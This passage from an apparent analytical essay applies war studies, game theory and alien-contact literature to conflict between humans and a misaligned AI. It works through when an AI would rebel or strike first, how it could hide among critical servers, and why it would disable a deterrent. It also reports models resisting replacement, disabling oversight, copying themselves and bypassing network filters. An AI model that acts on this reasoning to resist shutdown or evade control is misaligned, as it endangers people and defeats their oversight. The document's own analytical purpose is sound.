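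Mack argues that this difference in stakes causes political trouble for the stronger side. Its government can't ask for full mobilization when the country is in no danger, and Mack adds that the war has to compete with its other goals for money and attention. If victory doesn't come quickly, people start to ask why they are paying for the war. At the peak of the Vietnam War, American troops there amounted to less than a quarter of one percent of the US population. The United States still had soldiers to send, but sending more became politically impossible. The insurgents therefore didn't have to defeat the larger army if they could keep the war going.

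In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) doubts that power predicts resolve as well as Mack's theory implies. Britain fought two tiny Boer republics in southern Africa because it had convinced itself that its whole empire depended on the region, and American leaders came to see Vietnam as a test of their country's credibility. The theory also doesn't explain why some of these wars end quickly, or why the weaker side has won more often over time.

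To identify wars between unequal sides, Arreguín-Toft multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the result for the stronger side, because powerful states have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. A country with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent would pass this threshold, so many of these wars may have been far less lopsided than the one Cortés started.

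Arreguín-Toft's book *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005) covers 200 wars between unequal sides from 1800 to 2003. The stronger side won 71.5% of them, but its share of victories fell steadily.

| Period | Number of wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

The table leaves out the wars that began in Afghanistan and Iraq in the early 2000s, but the overall figure includes them. The totals add up only if Arreguín-Toft counted both as victories for the stronger side. The Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021, so at least one of those victories depended on when he stopped counting.

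His own explanation is that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies combine. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by attacking its army. An indirect strategy tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight. A weak defender does this through guerrilla warfare, and a strong attacker does it through what he calls barbarism, such as killing civilians or putting them in camps. If both sides choose the same kind of strategy, the stronger side should win quickly because nothing offsets its advantage. If they choose different kinds, the war drags on, and the political pressure that Mack describes has time to build.

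A reading note by the French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces results from Arreguín-Toft's book. The stronger side won 76.8% of 151 wars in which the two sides' approaches matched, and 36.4% of 22 wars in which they differed. The wars with different approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years compared with 2.7. But 22 wars is a small sample, and 8 wins out of 22 is consistent with a true rate of about 17% to 59%. Some wars are also hard to classify. Arreguín-Toft says the United States fought four different contests in Vietnam and won two, so he had to decide which combination of strategies represented the whole war.

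The theory explains less of the trend than he suggests. Wars in which the two sides used different approaches rose from 5.9% of the total in 1800–1849 to 22.2% after 1950. If the stronger side had consistently won 76.8% of wars with similar approaches and 36.4% of those with different ones, its overall win rate would have fallen from about 74% to about 68%. It actually fell by almost 40 points, so most of the drop must have had other causes, such as nationalism, the spread of modern weapons or outside support for the weaker side.

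Choosing when to start a war doesn't guarantee success, either. Lindley and Schildkraut found that the states that started wars won more than 70% of the time before 1900, but only about a third of the time since 1945. If the states that started wars since 1945 expected to win, most of them were wrong.

### Who would have these advantages against an AI

The weaker side in these wars usually had more to lose, knew the terrain, and faced an opponent whose public grew tired of fighting. In a conflict between humans and an AI, either side might have these advantages, depending on which was weaker at the time.

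At first the AI would be weaker. If its operators meant to delete it, it would be fighting for its existence, while the operators might see it as one technical problem among many and worry more about lost revenue. Under Mack's theory, this difference in stakes would favor the AI. That would change if people realized they could lose control of the future, because the war would then be total for them as well, and Mack expects few internal divisions when both sides are fighting to survive. An AI would therefore benefit from making the conflict look small for as long as possible.

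A weak AI could also fight like a guerrilla. Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and people who support them, whether knowingly or not. Mack notes that urban guerrillas hide in the anonymity of a city, and an AI could hide among the millions of servers that run banks and hospitals. People could shut down all the servers it might be using, but they would also lose the services they depend on, so the AI would be relying on them not to do it.

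This is a risky bet, as the Boers discovered in their war with Britain. In 1900, after the British captured one of their capitals, the surviving Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender. According to Arreguín-Toft, they chose to continue as guerrillas partly because they trusted the British to treat their families decently. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British concentration camps, and Britain won the war.

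If the AI became the stronger side, humans would be betting, as weaker sides have in past wars, that their opponent would lose the will to fight before they did. They would know the ground and be willing to suffer a great deal, but the AI might have no voters or parents of dead soldiers pressing it to stop. It could still face political pressure, because its copies might disagree about whether the war was worth fighting and its human allies might desert it, but humans couldn't rely on television coverage of the destruction to create that pressure.

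The stronger side in most of these wars could also go home. France could leave Algeria and survive as a country, but the white settlers there had far more to lose, and some kept fighting after the French government had given up. An AI that ran on the Earth's electricity would be more like the settlers. It might still leave people in the mountains alone if fighting them wasn't worth the machines it would lose, but only if it didn't need the mountains and no longer feared what those people might do.

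Arreguín-Toft warns that guerrilla warfare can bring defenders more harm than they can bear if the attacker wants to destroy them as a people. An attacker can also destroy their hiding places. In the nineteenth century, Russia had trouble defeating the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus because they attacked from thick forests and retreated to mountain strongholds. Russia eventually won after cutting down the forests and bringing up heavy artillery. An AI with enough drones and sensors might be able to find people in a forest without clearing it. The difficulties of occupation that Weisiger describes would protect people only if the AI wanted something from them.

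### Failed expeditions

Kokotajlo anticipates the objection that he chose convenient examples. He replies that three such successes from the same small region and period are unlikely to be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors didn't have many failures for each success. He also says he had never heard of Afonso when he started writing, but predicted from the other two cases that a third must exist, and then found it.

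However, Kokotajlo was looking for conquests, so his examples leave out expeditions that failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the Spanish force that Cortés defeated, landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men. About 300 of them marched inland, and four reached Spanish Mexico eight years later. Afonso attacked Aden, the port near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513 and failed to take it, although Kokotajlo says he completed his plan that year.

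Better-equipped invaders have also failed. Arreguín-Toft's list of wars that the stronger side lost includes Britain's invasion of Afghanistan in 1838, Italy's war against Ethiopia in 1895 and France's attempt to control Mexico from 1862 to 1867. The French had much better weapons than Cortés and could learn from three more centuries of European conquest, but by then Mexicans had long been familiar with Europeans.

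The successes could also share a region and period because the attempts did. Suppose Spain and Portugal sent out 30 small expeditions, each with a 10% chance of a spectacular victory. The chance of at least three such victories would be about 59%, even though each expedition would probably fail. The conquests by Cortés and Pizarro are also not independent tests, since Pizarro could copy Cortés and the same diseases helped them both.

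Arreguín-Toft counts only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, so his figures leave out peoples who surrendered without much of a fight because they expected to lose. Including these cases would raise the stronger side's success rate.

Kokotajlo claims only that such conquests are "occasionally possible", and one real example is enough to show that. But to estimate an AI's chance of success, we would also need to know how many small forces failed, which is hard to count because many of them left no survivors to describe what happened.

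## Whether mutual fear leads to a first strike

The Spaniards who attacked the Aztecs and Incas wanted what those empires had. Wars can also start between two sides that would prefer peace, if each believes the other is about to attack. An AI that only wanted to keep running and operators who only wanted to keep control of it might fight for this reason.

### How fear can start a fight

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the householder might shoot because he expects the burglar to shoot, and the burglar might shoot because he thinks the householder expects to be shot at. Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

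Suppose each side can either wait or strike, with these payoffs to itself:

| | Opponent waits | Opponent strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4 | 0 |
| Strike | 3 | 1 |

Peace is the best outcome for both. But if one side thinks there is a chance q that the other will strike, it can expect 4(1 − q) from waiting and 3(1 − q) + q from striking. Striking pays once q exceeds one half. If the payoff for striking a waiting opponent rises from 3 to 3.8, the threshold falls to one sixth, so a side that still prefers peace would attack an opponent that is probably peaceful too. In general, if that payoff is f, the threshold is

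(4 − f) / (5 − f),

which reaches zero when f is 4.

In *Causes of War*, a survey of economic models of conflict, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) call this the Hobbesian trap. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought most people would keep the peace if they were sure others would. But some people are wicked, and since nobody can tell which, even peaceful people have a reason to strike first. The result is a pre-emptive war, as distinct from a preventive war, which a side starts because it expects to be weaker later.

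Mutual fear can lead to a first strike even if few people are wicked. Suppose each side is equally likely to be any of ten types, and neither knows the other's type. The first type always strikes. The second strikes if it thinks the chance of being attacked is at least 10%, the third if it thinks the chance is at least 20%, and so on up to the tenth, which needs 90%. Because the first type always strikes, the chance of an attack is at least 10%, so the second type strikes too. That raises the chance to 20%, so the third type strikes, and this continues until all ten strike, although nine of them wanted peace. If the second type needed 15% instead, the 10% chance from the first type wouldn't be enough to make it strike, and the other nine types could wait as long as they trusted each other to work this out.

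The usual historical example is the summer of 1914. Baliga and Sjöström quote one account in which each power rushed to mobilize because it feared that waiting would let the enemy strike a decisive blow first. But they also mention the historian Fritz Fischer, who argued that Germany wanted to expand. Historians still disagree about Germany's motives a century later, so people are unlikely to work out an AI's motives in the middle of a crisis.

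Preparing to defend oneself can make the fear worse. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis analyzed how the steps one state takes to protect itself often make other states less safe. This dilemma is most dangerous when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Both conditions could hold for an AI and its operators. An AI might copy itself to another company's servers only as a backup, but its operators would see an escape. The operators might then build a faster off switch only for emergencies, but the AI would have to treat it as a better weapon.

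### What each side has to fear

Operators can threaten an AI without feeling hostile towards it. In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out that software companies routinely retire old products. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, a replacement with an 80% overlap would be worth much more to the owner, and the law allows the owner to delete the old system. Retraining might be just as bad for the AI as deletion, because the system left running would no longer pursue the original goals.

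The AI might also fear other AIs. A more obedient successor could take over its computers, or a rival company's system could gain control of the world first. Its operators couldn't remove the fear of a rival system by promising to leave the AI alone, because their promise would not bind the rival.

Humans fear losing control for good, which is a much greater loss than a company suffers by deleting a product, so operators might strike on very weak evidence. If they would lose only some revenue and a few weeks of work by deleting a harmless AI, their payoff for striking first might be 3.99 in the earlier example, and their threshold would then be about 1%. The AI could work this out too. Even if it would strike only when it thought the operators were more likely than not to attack, it might decide that they had probably passed their 1% threshold, and strike first.

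However, operators with a reliable off switch have less need to hurry. Waiting for clearer evidence does little harm, even if they have misjudged the AI, because they can still stop it later. The danger from mutual fear should therefore be greatest when they are no longer sure that the switch works.

Salib and Goldstein add that the people who decide on a shutdown don't bear all of its risks. The company gets the benefit of a better replacement, while an AI that resisted might attack anyone it expected to side with the company. This could make companies too quick to shut an AI down. They could also be too slow to shut down a dangerous but profitable AI, because they collect the profits while sharing the danger with everyone else.

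### When an AI would rebel and when it would wait

Whether an AI would fight depends on what it could gain by cooperating as well as on what it fears. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, treats the decision as a comparison of the expected values of fighting and cooperating. The "drives" are the reasons most AIs would have to keep running and gather resources. Shulman argues that they are less threatening in an AI that could plausibly defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of it, because such an AI is less likely to win and has less reason to prefer fighting to cooperation.

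One way to write the comparison is to let S be the value to the AI of a successful rebellion, F the value of a failed one and C the value of cooperating. Rebellion pays if its chance of success is greater than

(C − F) / (S − F).

With S set at 100 and F at 0, the answer depends entirely on how well the AI does by cooperating.

| The AI's position | C | Chance of success it would need |
|---|---|---|
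| It wants as many computers as possible and gets few by cooperating | 10 | 10% |
| It wants a modest number and gets nearly all of them by cooperating | 95 | 95% |
| It expects its operators to delete it whatever it does | 0 | Anything above zero |

The second row illustrates Shulman's suggestion to build AIs that would be satisfied with little if developers can't make them reliably safe. He also suggests credible commitments that would narrow the gap between the value to the AI of cooperating and of rebelling successfully. Humans could do this by offering the AI more or by making victory worth less. Salib and Goldstein mention a possible "dead hand" system that would destroy resources the AI wanted if it ever took over. If C is 60 and such a system cut S from 100 to 70, the chance of success needed to make rebellion worthwhile would rise from 60% to about 86%. But the system might go off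 by accident, and the AI would have a strong reason to disable it before doing anything else.

Threats of punishment work by lowering F. They fail in the third row of the table because, as Salib and Goldstein argue, an AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose by misbehaving.

The comparison also depends on timing. Suppose a growing AI has a 20% chance of winning now and would have a 60% chance in a year, if it were still running. If r is the chance that its operators replace it during the year, waiting gives it a 0.6(1 − r) chance of winning. When r is 10%, that chance is 54%, so the AI should wait. When r is 95%, it is 3%, and an AI that intended to rebel would do better to act at once. The two options are equal when r is two-thirds.

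AI companies replace their models often. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it was retiring GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT. So an AI might rarely expect to have a year to grow. It could still choose to wait if it expected its successor to share its goals, or if it thought good behavior would delay its replacement. Otherwise, frequent replacement might provoke early rebellions with poor chances of success, which would be dangerous but would also warn people about the problem. Salib and Goldstein cite two studies, first posted in December 2024, in which models facing replacement made deliberate mistakes, tried to disable their oversight or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Tests since 2025 have found that some newer models also resist replacement, mostly in invented scenarios.

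### A game in which attacking always pays

Salib and Goldstein think humans and AIs will by default be in a worse position than Schelling's householder and burglar. They consider AIs whose goals conflict with ours, who can reason about what other agents will do, and who have roughly human-level power. The AI and humanity each choose whether to attack or ignore the other.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
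|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it includes anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. Salib and Goldstein assume that either side would try to disable the other permanently, because a limited attack would leave an enemy able to retaliate. For instance, an AI that killed only the executive trying to shut it down would soon face many more opponents. Ignoring means leaving the other side alone and pursuing one's own goals.

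If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking back and nothing by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Mutual attack is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone. It also has the lowest combined total, 2,000, compared with 6,000 for peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

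The exact numbers don't matter as long as they stay in the same order. Salib and Goldstein justify that order with four assumptions: a successful attacker gains the resources its opponent would have used, attacks destroy some of what exists, attacking is better than having to defend, and two attacks destroy more than one.

This conclusion depends on the first assumption outweighing the second. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 2,900 instead of 5,000, both sides would prefer peace, and each would attack only if it thought the other was more than about 9% likely to attack. That would be Schelling's problem again, which assurances could help to solve. Salib and Goldstein accept that other models are possible, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma because it applies widely and is the hardest case to resolve. Those are good reasons to look for a solution to it, but they don't show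 that an AI would gain more from attacking than from peace. An AI that relied on people to repair its computers and run its power stations might well gain less.

### Why a right not to be shut down would fail

Salib and Goldstein test whether making it illegal to delete an AI would calm one that fears deletion. They suppose that humans may still make the AI work for them but face a legal penalty if they destroy it. With the right numbers, this works. If humans exploit the AI and it obeys, humans get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. Humans are safe here only while they exploit the AI, because if they left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

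The arrangement is fragile, though. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to keep exploiting it, so the total to divide must exceed 4,000. If a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the total would be too small and no right of this kind could prevent a war.

The AI would also have to believe that humans would keep their word. This right takes from humans whatever it gives the AI, so humans would be tempted to repeal it later. If the AI expected a repeal, it would have the same reasons to attack as before.

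### Trade instead of a treaty

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights. An AI and a company couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, since after a serious breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But they could rely on small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes, and then make another deal the next week. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue so that nobody could force it to accept bad terms by threatening to destroy it.

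In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000 but ends the game. Trades can be repeated, and after 1,667 of them each side has earned 5,001, so a long future of trading is worth more than conquest. Because humans also gain from every trade, they have a reason to keep respecting the AI's rights.

Salib and Goldstein support this with evidence about people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. But all of this evidence is about humans, who can't switch each other off or copy themselves. The European powers also traded heavily with each other before they went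 to war in 1914.

Another weakness of the model is that it leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but that is true only of a very patient trader. If each round counts for a fraction γ of the one before, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. Even an AI that cares equally about all future rounds would gain more by attacking if the chance of trade ending were above 0.06% per round. With one trade a week, that is about 3% a year, and the chance would be much higher for a model whose owner might replace it within months. Larger trades would raise the limit, to 6% per round if each were worth 300.

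The result also requires that neither side knows when trading will stop, but an AI with a retirement date would know roughly when its last round would be. In a final round, attacking is worth far more than one last trade, so each side would expect an attack then and want to strike one round earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

Even if trade lasts, it doesn't remove the danger from fear. If one side attacks, the other still does better to attack than to keep offering contracts, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium alongside peace. Suppose each side expects to earn V from trading. It will attack if it puts the chance of an attack by the other above

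(V − 5,000) / (V − 4,000).

When V is 5,001, the threshold is about 0.1%, so the slightest suspicion would be enough to prompt an attack. When V is 10,000, it is 83%. The proposed rights would therefore improve on a game in which attacking is always the better choice, because attacking would be better only if the other side seemed likely enough to attack. But trade would have to be worth much more than conquest before either side could feel secure.

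Property rights could also strengthen the AI. Baliga and Sjöström describe a government that makes rebels more dangerous by paying them off. They call this Ethelred's trap, after an English king who tried to buy peace from Danish invaders. An AI that spent its wages on computers would have a better chance of winning a later war, although humans would have their vaccines.

### AIs that need nothing from people

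Trade can prevent war only while humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they still could even after AIs become better than people at every task. They give the example of a tax lawyer who bills clients $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost work, so she hires an accountant who takes twice as long but charges $300. Similarly, an AI that wanted to discover prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers, because any chip it used to control a repair robot would be unavailable for finding primes.

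The argument works if the AI is short of chips, since people can live without those, but it has a problem if the AI is short of energy. An AI that could maintain its servers with less energy than human workers consume would gain by taking control of the power supply and leaving people without any. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, and they exclude AIs strong enough to overpower humanity reliably. Their proposal therefore offers little protection against the superintelligence that worries MIRI, unless that AI still needed human labor.

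### Two players with two choices

Salib and Goldstein treat each side as a single player, as many models of war do. They suggest this may be accurate for the AI side if the first human-level system runs as many copies with identical goals. It is less accurate for humans, since one company might respect contracts with its AI while another broke them. An AI that couldn't tell which kind of company it was dealing with might distrust both.

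Their basic game also has a single round, in which both sides choose at once. In reality, operators can watch what an AI does, restrict it a little and see how it responds. The AI can take small steps too. Goldstein suggests elsewhere that AIs might begin acting together by refusing to work for particular companies. Each side can learn about the other from steps like these before either has to risk everything. Alien civilizations in the "dark forest" theory can't easily do this. But small steps can also start the spiral that Jervis described, if each side mistakes the other's caution for preparation for an attack.

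In 2026, two AI companies responded to incidents involving their own systems by stopping some of their work, a response between attacking the systems and ignoring them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). After disclosing that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

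OpenAI went further in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent got around a network filter during training on September 20 and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and inference with tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in tests.

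These were responses to things the systems had done, so they are weak evidence about whether humans would strike first out of fear. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also don't seem to have been defending themselves against OpenAI. But the pauses show that companies will give up some time and revenue to restrain a system without destroying it, at least when they can still stop it easily.

An AI should also have less reason to strike first if it expects a temporary pause rather than deletion. In the first example, an AI that waited while humans struck got a payoff of 0. If the strike only paused the AI, its payoff might be 0.5, and it would then strike first only if it thought the chance of a human strike was above two-thirds, instead of one half. If its payoff were 1 or more, fear alone would never make striking first worthwhile. But the AI would have to believe that its operators would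 restart it with its goals unchanged, and operators who pause a model because of what it did will often want to change its goals.

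## First contact with extraterrestrials as a model

Writers on alien contact have long asked what two civilizations would do if they found each other across interstellar space. Their problem resembles the one posed by a more intelligent AI, because one side would probably be far more capable than the other and neither would know what the other wanted. But operators can pause an AI because it runs on their machines, and the two civilizations would have no option that mild.

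### The dark forest argument

The best-known pessimistic answer comes from *The Dark Forest* (2008), a novel by the Chinese science fiction writer Liu Cixin. It offers a solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the galaxy seems to have had room and time for many civilizations, yet we have found no sign of any. In the novel, civilizations are like armed hunters in a dark forest, who keep quiet because noise attracts bullets. The argument runs as follows:

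1. Survival is a civilization's first need.
2. Civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same, so they will eventually compete.
3. Nobody can verify a stranger's intentions. Peaceful and hostile civilizations would send the same friendly message, and each side must also wonder what the other suspects. Liu calls this the chain of suspicion.
4. Technology can leap ahead, so a civilization that looks harmless today may be the stronger one before anybody can check on it.
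5. A civilization should therefore stay silent and destroy any other it finds.

Distance makes the fourth step more plausible than it sounds. A reply from a planet 50 light years away would arrive a century after the question was sent. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a ship flies toward Earth at almost the speed of light. Its crew would see humans go from hunting and gathering to launching space probes in less than a year, and would have a strong motive to hide or attack.

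*Dark Forest Theory* (Ou, 2026) models the argument as a game, with proofs checked by computer, and shows that the first two steps alone don't lead to the fifth. Peace could last if civilizations could verify each other's intentions, if somebody could enforce treaties, if defending were much easier than attacking, or if the two sides dealt with each other often enough.

In Ou's model, a strike destroys its target with probability q. If it fails, it reveals the attacker, and the target's return strike succeeds with the same probability. Let r be the chance that the other side will strike. Waiting then carries a risk of destruction of rq, and striking carries a risk of (1 − q)q. If survival matters far more than the cost of the weapon, striking is better when r exceeds

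1 − q.

A civilization whose weapons work 90% of the time should strike if it sees more than a 10% chance of being attacked, while one whose weapons work 20% of the time should wait unless that chance is above 80%. The chain of suspicion therefore doesn't always end in war, although Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, found in simulations that thinking about what the other side thinks makes war more likely. Ou's case for silence is stronger because it assumes only that some civilizations are hostile, that broadcasting raises the chance of being discovered, and that the loss from extinction is large enough.

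In Ou's basic calculation, a successful attacker also escapes punishment. If there is instead a chance v that a witness destroys the attacker afterwards, the threshold becomes 1 − q + v. With q at 0.9 and v at 0.2, it rises from 10% to 30%. Liu's conclusion thus depends on three conditions: strangers can't communicate reliably, strikes require few resources and nearly always destroy their target, and the attacker stays hidden.

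### Other ways contact could go

Liu's story is one of many possibilities. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) sorts them by their effect on us.

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Beneficial | We detect aliens and learn that we are not alone; they help us cure diseases; they attack and we win |
| Neutral | They hide from us, live too far away or turn out to be dull; they need our help and become a mild nuisance |
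| Harmful on purpose | They enslave us or take our resources; they destroy us to protect other civilizations |
| Harmful by accident | They bring a disease; they lose control of an AI or of self-replicating probes; meeting them demoralizes us |

Baum and his colleagues gave no probabilities, and warned that harm isn't necessarily likely just because they described many harmful scenarios. They were more confident about the outcome of a fight, which they said we would be "almost guaranteed to lose". Humans have had radio for only about a century, so any civilization we meet is probably much older than ours.

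They also suggested that civilizations that last long enough to meet us may be unusually peaceful. One that kept expanding exponentially would probably have reached us already, unless it collapsed first, and aggressive ones may tend to destroy themselves. This reasoning doesn't apply to a new AI, which would not have had to survive thousands of years of its own mistakes.

Another of their scenarios applies better to AI. Aliens who cared impartially about all civilizations might still destroy ours if our growth seemed to threaten the rest, and they would do it early, while it was easy. An unselfish AI could similarly be dangerous if it cared about something that humans were damaging.

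### Whether deterrence could hold

*MAD with Aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) compared a preventive attack on another civilization with American plans for a preventive war against the Soviet Union. In 1954, a study group advising the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed provoking a war before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States. The proposal failed partly because some Soviet warheads would have survived to hit American cities.

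Interstellar strikes might be cheap. By Korhonen's figures, a one-ton probe traveling at three-quarters of the speed of light carries as much energy as 11 billion tons of TNT, compared with about 6.5 billion for all the nuclear weapons on Earth. The difficulty is making the strike final. The attacker has to identify the right targets, hit them, destroy the victim's ability to retaliate for good, and hope that no other civilization decides to stop it. If each of these has a 95% chance of going well, the chance of punishment is

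1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%.

At 90% each, it is about 34%. To get it below 1%, the attacker would need roughly 99.75% each time.

The attacker would also be working from old information. Even if a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbors would be about 200 light years apart, so an attack would arrive at least 400 years after the events that prompted it. A few survivors could be enough to rebuild. Korhonen says that 5,000 people could become seven billion in little more than 700 years if their numbers grew by 1% a year. It would take about 1,400 years at that rate, and 700 would need growth of 2%, but either is a short time for an attacker that wanted permanent safety.

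Finally, a weak civilization might be bait. A stronger one could imitate a beginner's radio signals to see who attacks, then destroy the attacker.

Korhonen's argument holds for an attacker that has something to fear. If the attacker has nothing to fear, he argues instead that it would have little reason to bother us because it could get what it needed more easily elsewhere. He admits that aliens might attack for reasons of their own, or become practically invulnerable. A new AI is a harder case because it would start out on Earth and need the same electricity and chips that people use.

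*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines witnesses more closely. Of sixteen treatments of the decision to strike, ten assume that everyone who could act is already known, an assumption Dam drops. In one example, a civilization faces a neighbor that is certain to keep attacking. If the civilization strikes, it can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 of the next three periods, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing. But striking is guaranteed to remain the better choice only if the civilization estimates the chance that some unseen party will act at 44.5% or less. Over 200 further periods, that limit falls to 3.9%.

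Above the limit, striking might still be right, depending on what the unseen party would do. It might punish the attacker, help the attacker or destroy the neighbor first. Dam's result therefore undermines any case for striking first that considers only the two sides that have met, though it doesn't show that peace is the better choice. The same problem arises on open computer networks, where a software agent can't be sure which other agents are present.

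A forum post called *ASI Game Theory* extends this comparison to argue that a superintelligence has a reason to avoid hostility, because older superintelligences elsewhere in the galaxy might destroy a hostile newcomer. This is weak protection, since nobody knows whether they exist, and they might be too far away to notice. An AI that did fear them might also want to silence humanity's radio transmitters to avoid being detected.

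### Sending messages into space

Astronomers disagree about whether humans should advertise their presence. In 2010 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that a visit from aliens could go as badly for us as Columbus's arrival did for Native Americans. Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, agreed that transmitting may be unwise and called for a moratorium on transmitting, but not on listening, until there was an international consensus.

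Supporters of messaging answer that it is too late to hide. According to *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (2012), some argue that aliens could detect life on Earth from the sunlight it reflects, and that ordinary radio communication already leaks into space. Korhonen adds that aliens strong enough to be invulnerable could probably find us without a message. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) reports that Douglas Vakoch, who heads an organization that promotes messaging, says sending a signal is a way to test whether anyone will reply. The same paper describes opponents who call messaging reckless but also doubt that aliens would detect or decode the messages. If aliens would not detect or decode them, the messages are useless but not dangerous.

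*Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) writes the value of a message as

p⟨M⟩ − C,

where p is the chance that aliens detect it, ⟨M⟩ is the average value to us of what follows, and C is the cost of sending it. We don't know whether ⟨M⟩ is positive or negative, so a better transmitter might make the decision better or worse. The paper concludes that the question is undecidable.

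Baum and his colleagues advised against sending aliens details of human biology, because a hostile listener could use them to design a weapon. Humans can no longer withhold these details from AI, because AI companies have already trained their systems on biology textbooks.

### "That Alien Message"

In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), humans are the superintelligence and have an average IQ of 140. One day stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in what looks like a code. After a month and a half and about four million bits, the flickering stops for ten years. Physicists compare each batch of bits with the next and work out that they are pictures of objects in a world with more dimensions than ours.

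Humans gradually realize that they live in a simulation on a computer in that world, and that the senders, who run it, are slow and not very bright. The humans think it is dangerous for such stupid beings to have so much power. They pretend to be stupid too, persuade the senders to give them internet access, and trick somebody into mixing the contents of vials to produce tiny machines. This takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans.

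Rational Animations' *That Alien Message* (2024), a film of the story, uses it to illustrate the advantages a superintelligence could have even under tight constraints. Yudkowsky's own moral is that humans, including Einstein, learn far less from their data than is possible. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. Its learning would still be limited, because one bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But even ten bits could in principle narrow 1,024 equally likely explanations down to one.

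However, the bits help only if they bear on the question. For an apple that falls one meter, the predictions of Einstein's and Newton's theories differ by no more than about a billionth of a meter, while one pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimeter. Three frames could suggest general relativity to a brilliant mind but would give it almost no reason to prefer that theory to Newton's. Yudkowsky claims only that general relativity would be one hypothesis among others. Similarly, knowing the physics of the senders' world would leave open many possibilities for how the senders think, and anyone planning to deceive them would need to know which was true.

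The plot depends mostly on speed. The humans think about 60 billion times as fast as the senders. At the 10,000-fold speedup that MIRI imagines, three days of the senders' time would give the humans only 82 years. The story also assumes that the humans' machines work even though they were engineered only in simulation, and that humans stick to one secret plan for millions of years. On the other hand, a real AI doesn't need to be nearly so good at learning from little data, because its makers have given it a large amount of text.

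### How an AI differs from an alien civilization

| | Alien civilizations | A new AI and its operators | Mostly favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Decades or more for a reply, perhaps with no common language | Seconds, in human languages | Peace |
| Origin | Separate evolution | Humans train the AI and partly shape its goals | Peace |
| Inspection | Distant observation only | Operators can test copies of the AI | Peace |
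| Witnesses | Perhaps none | Other companies, governments and AIs | Peace |
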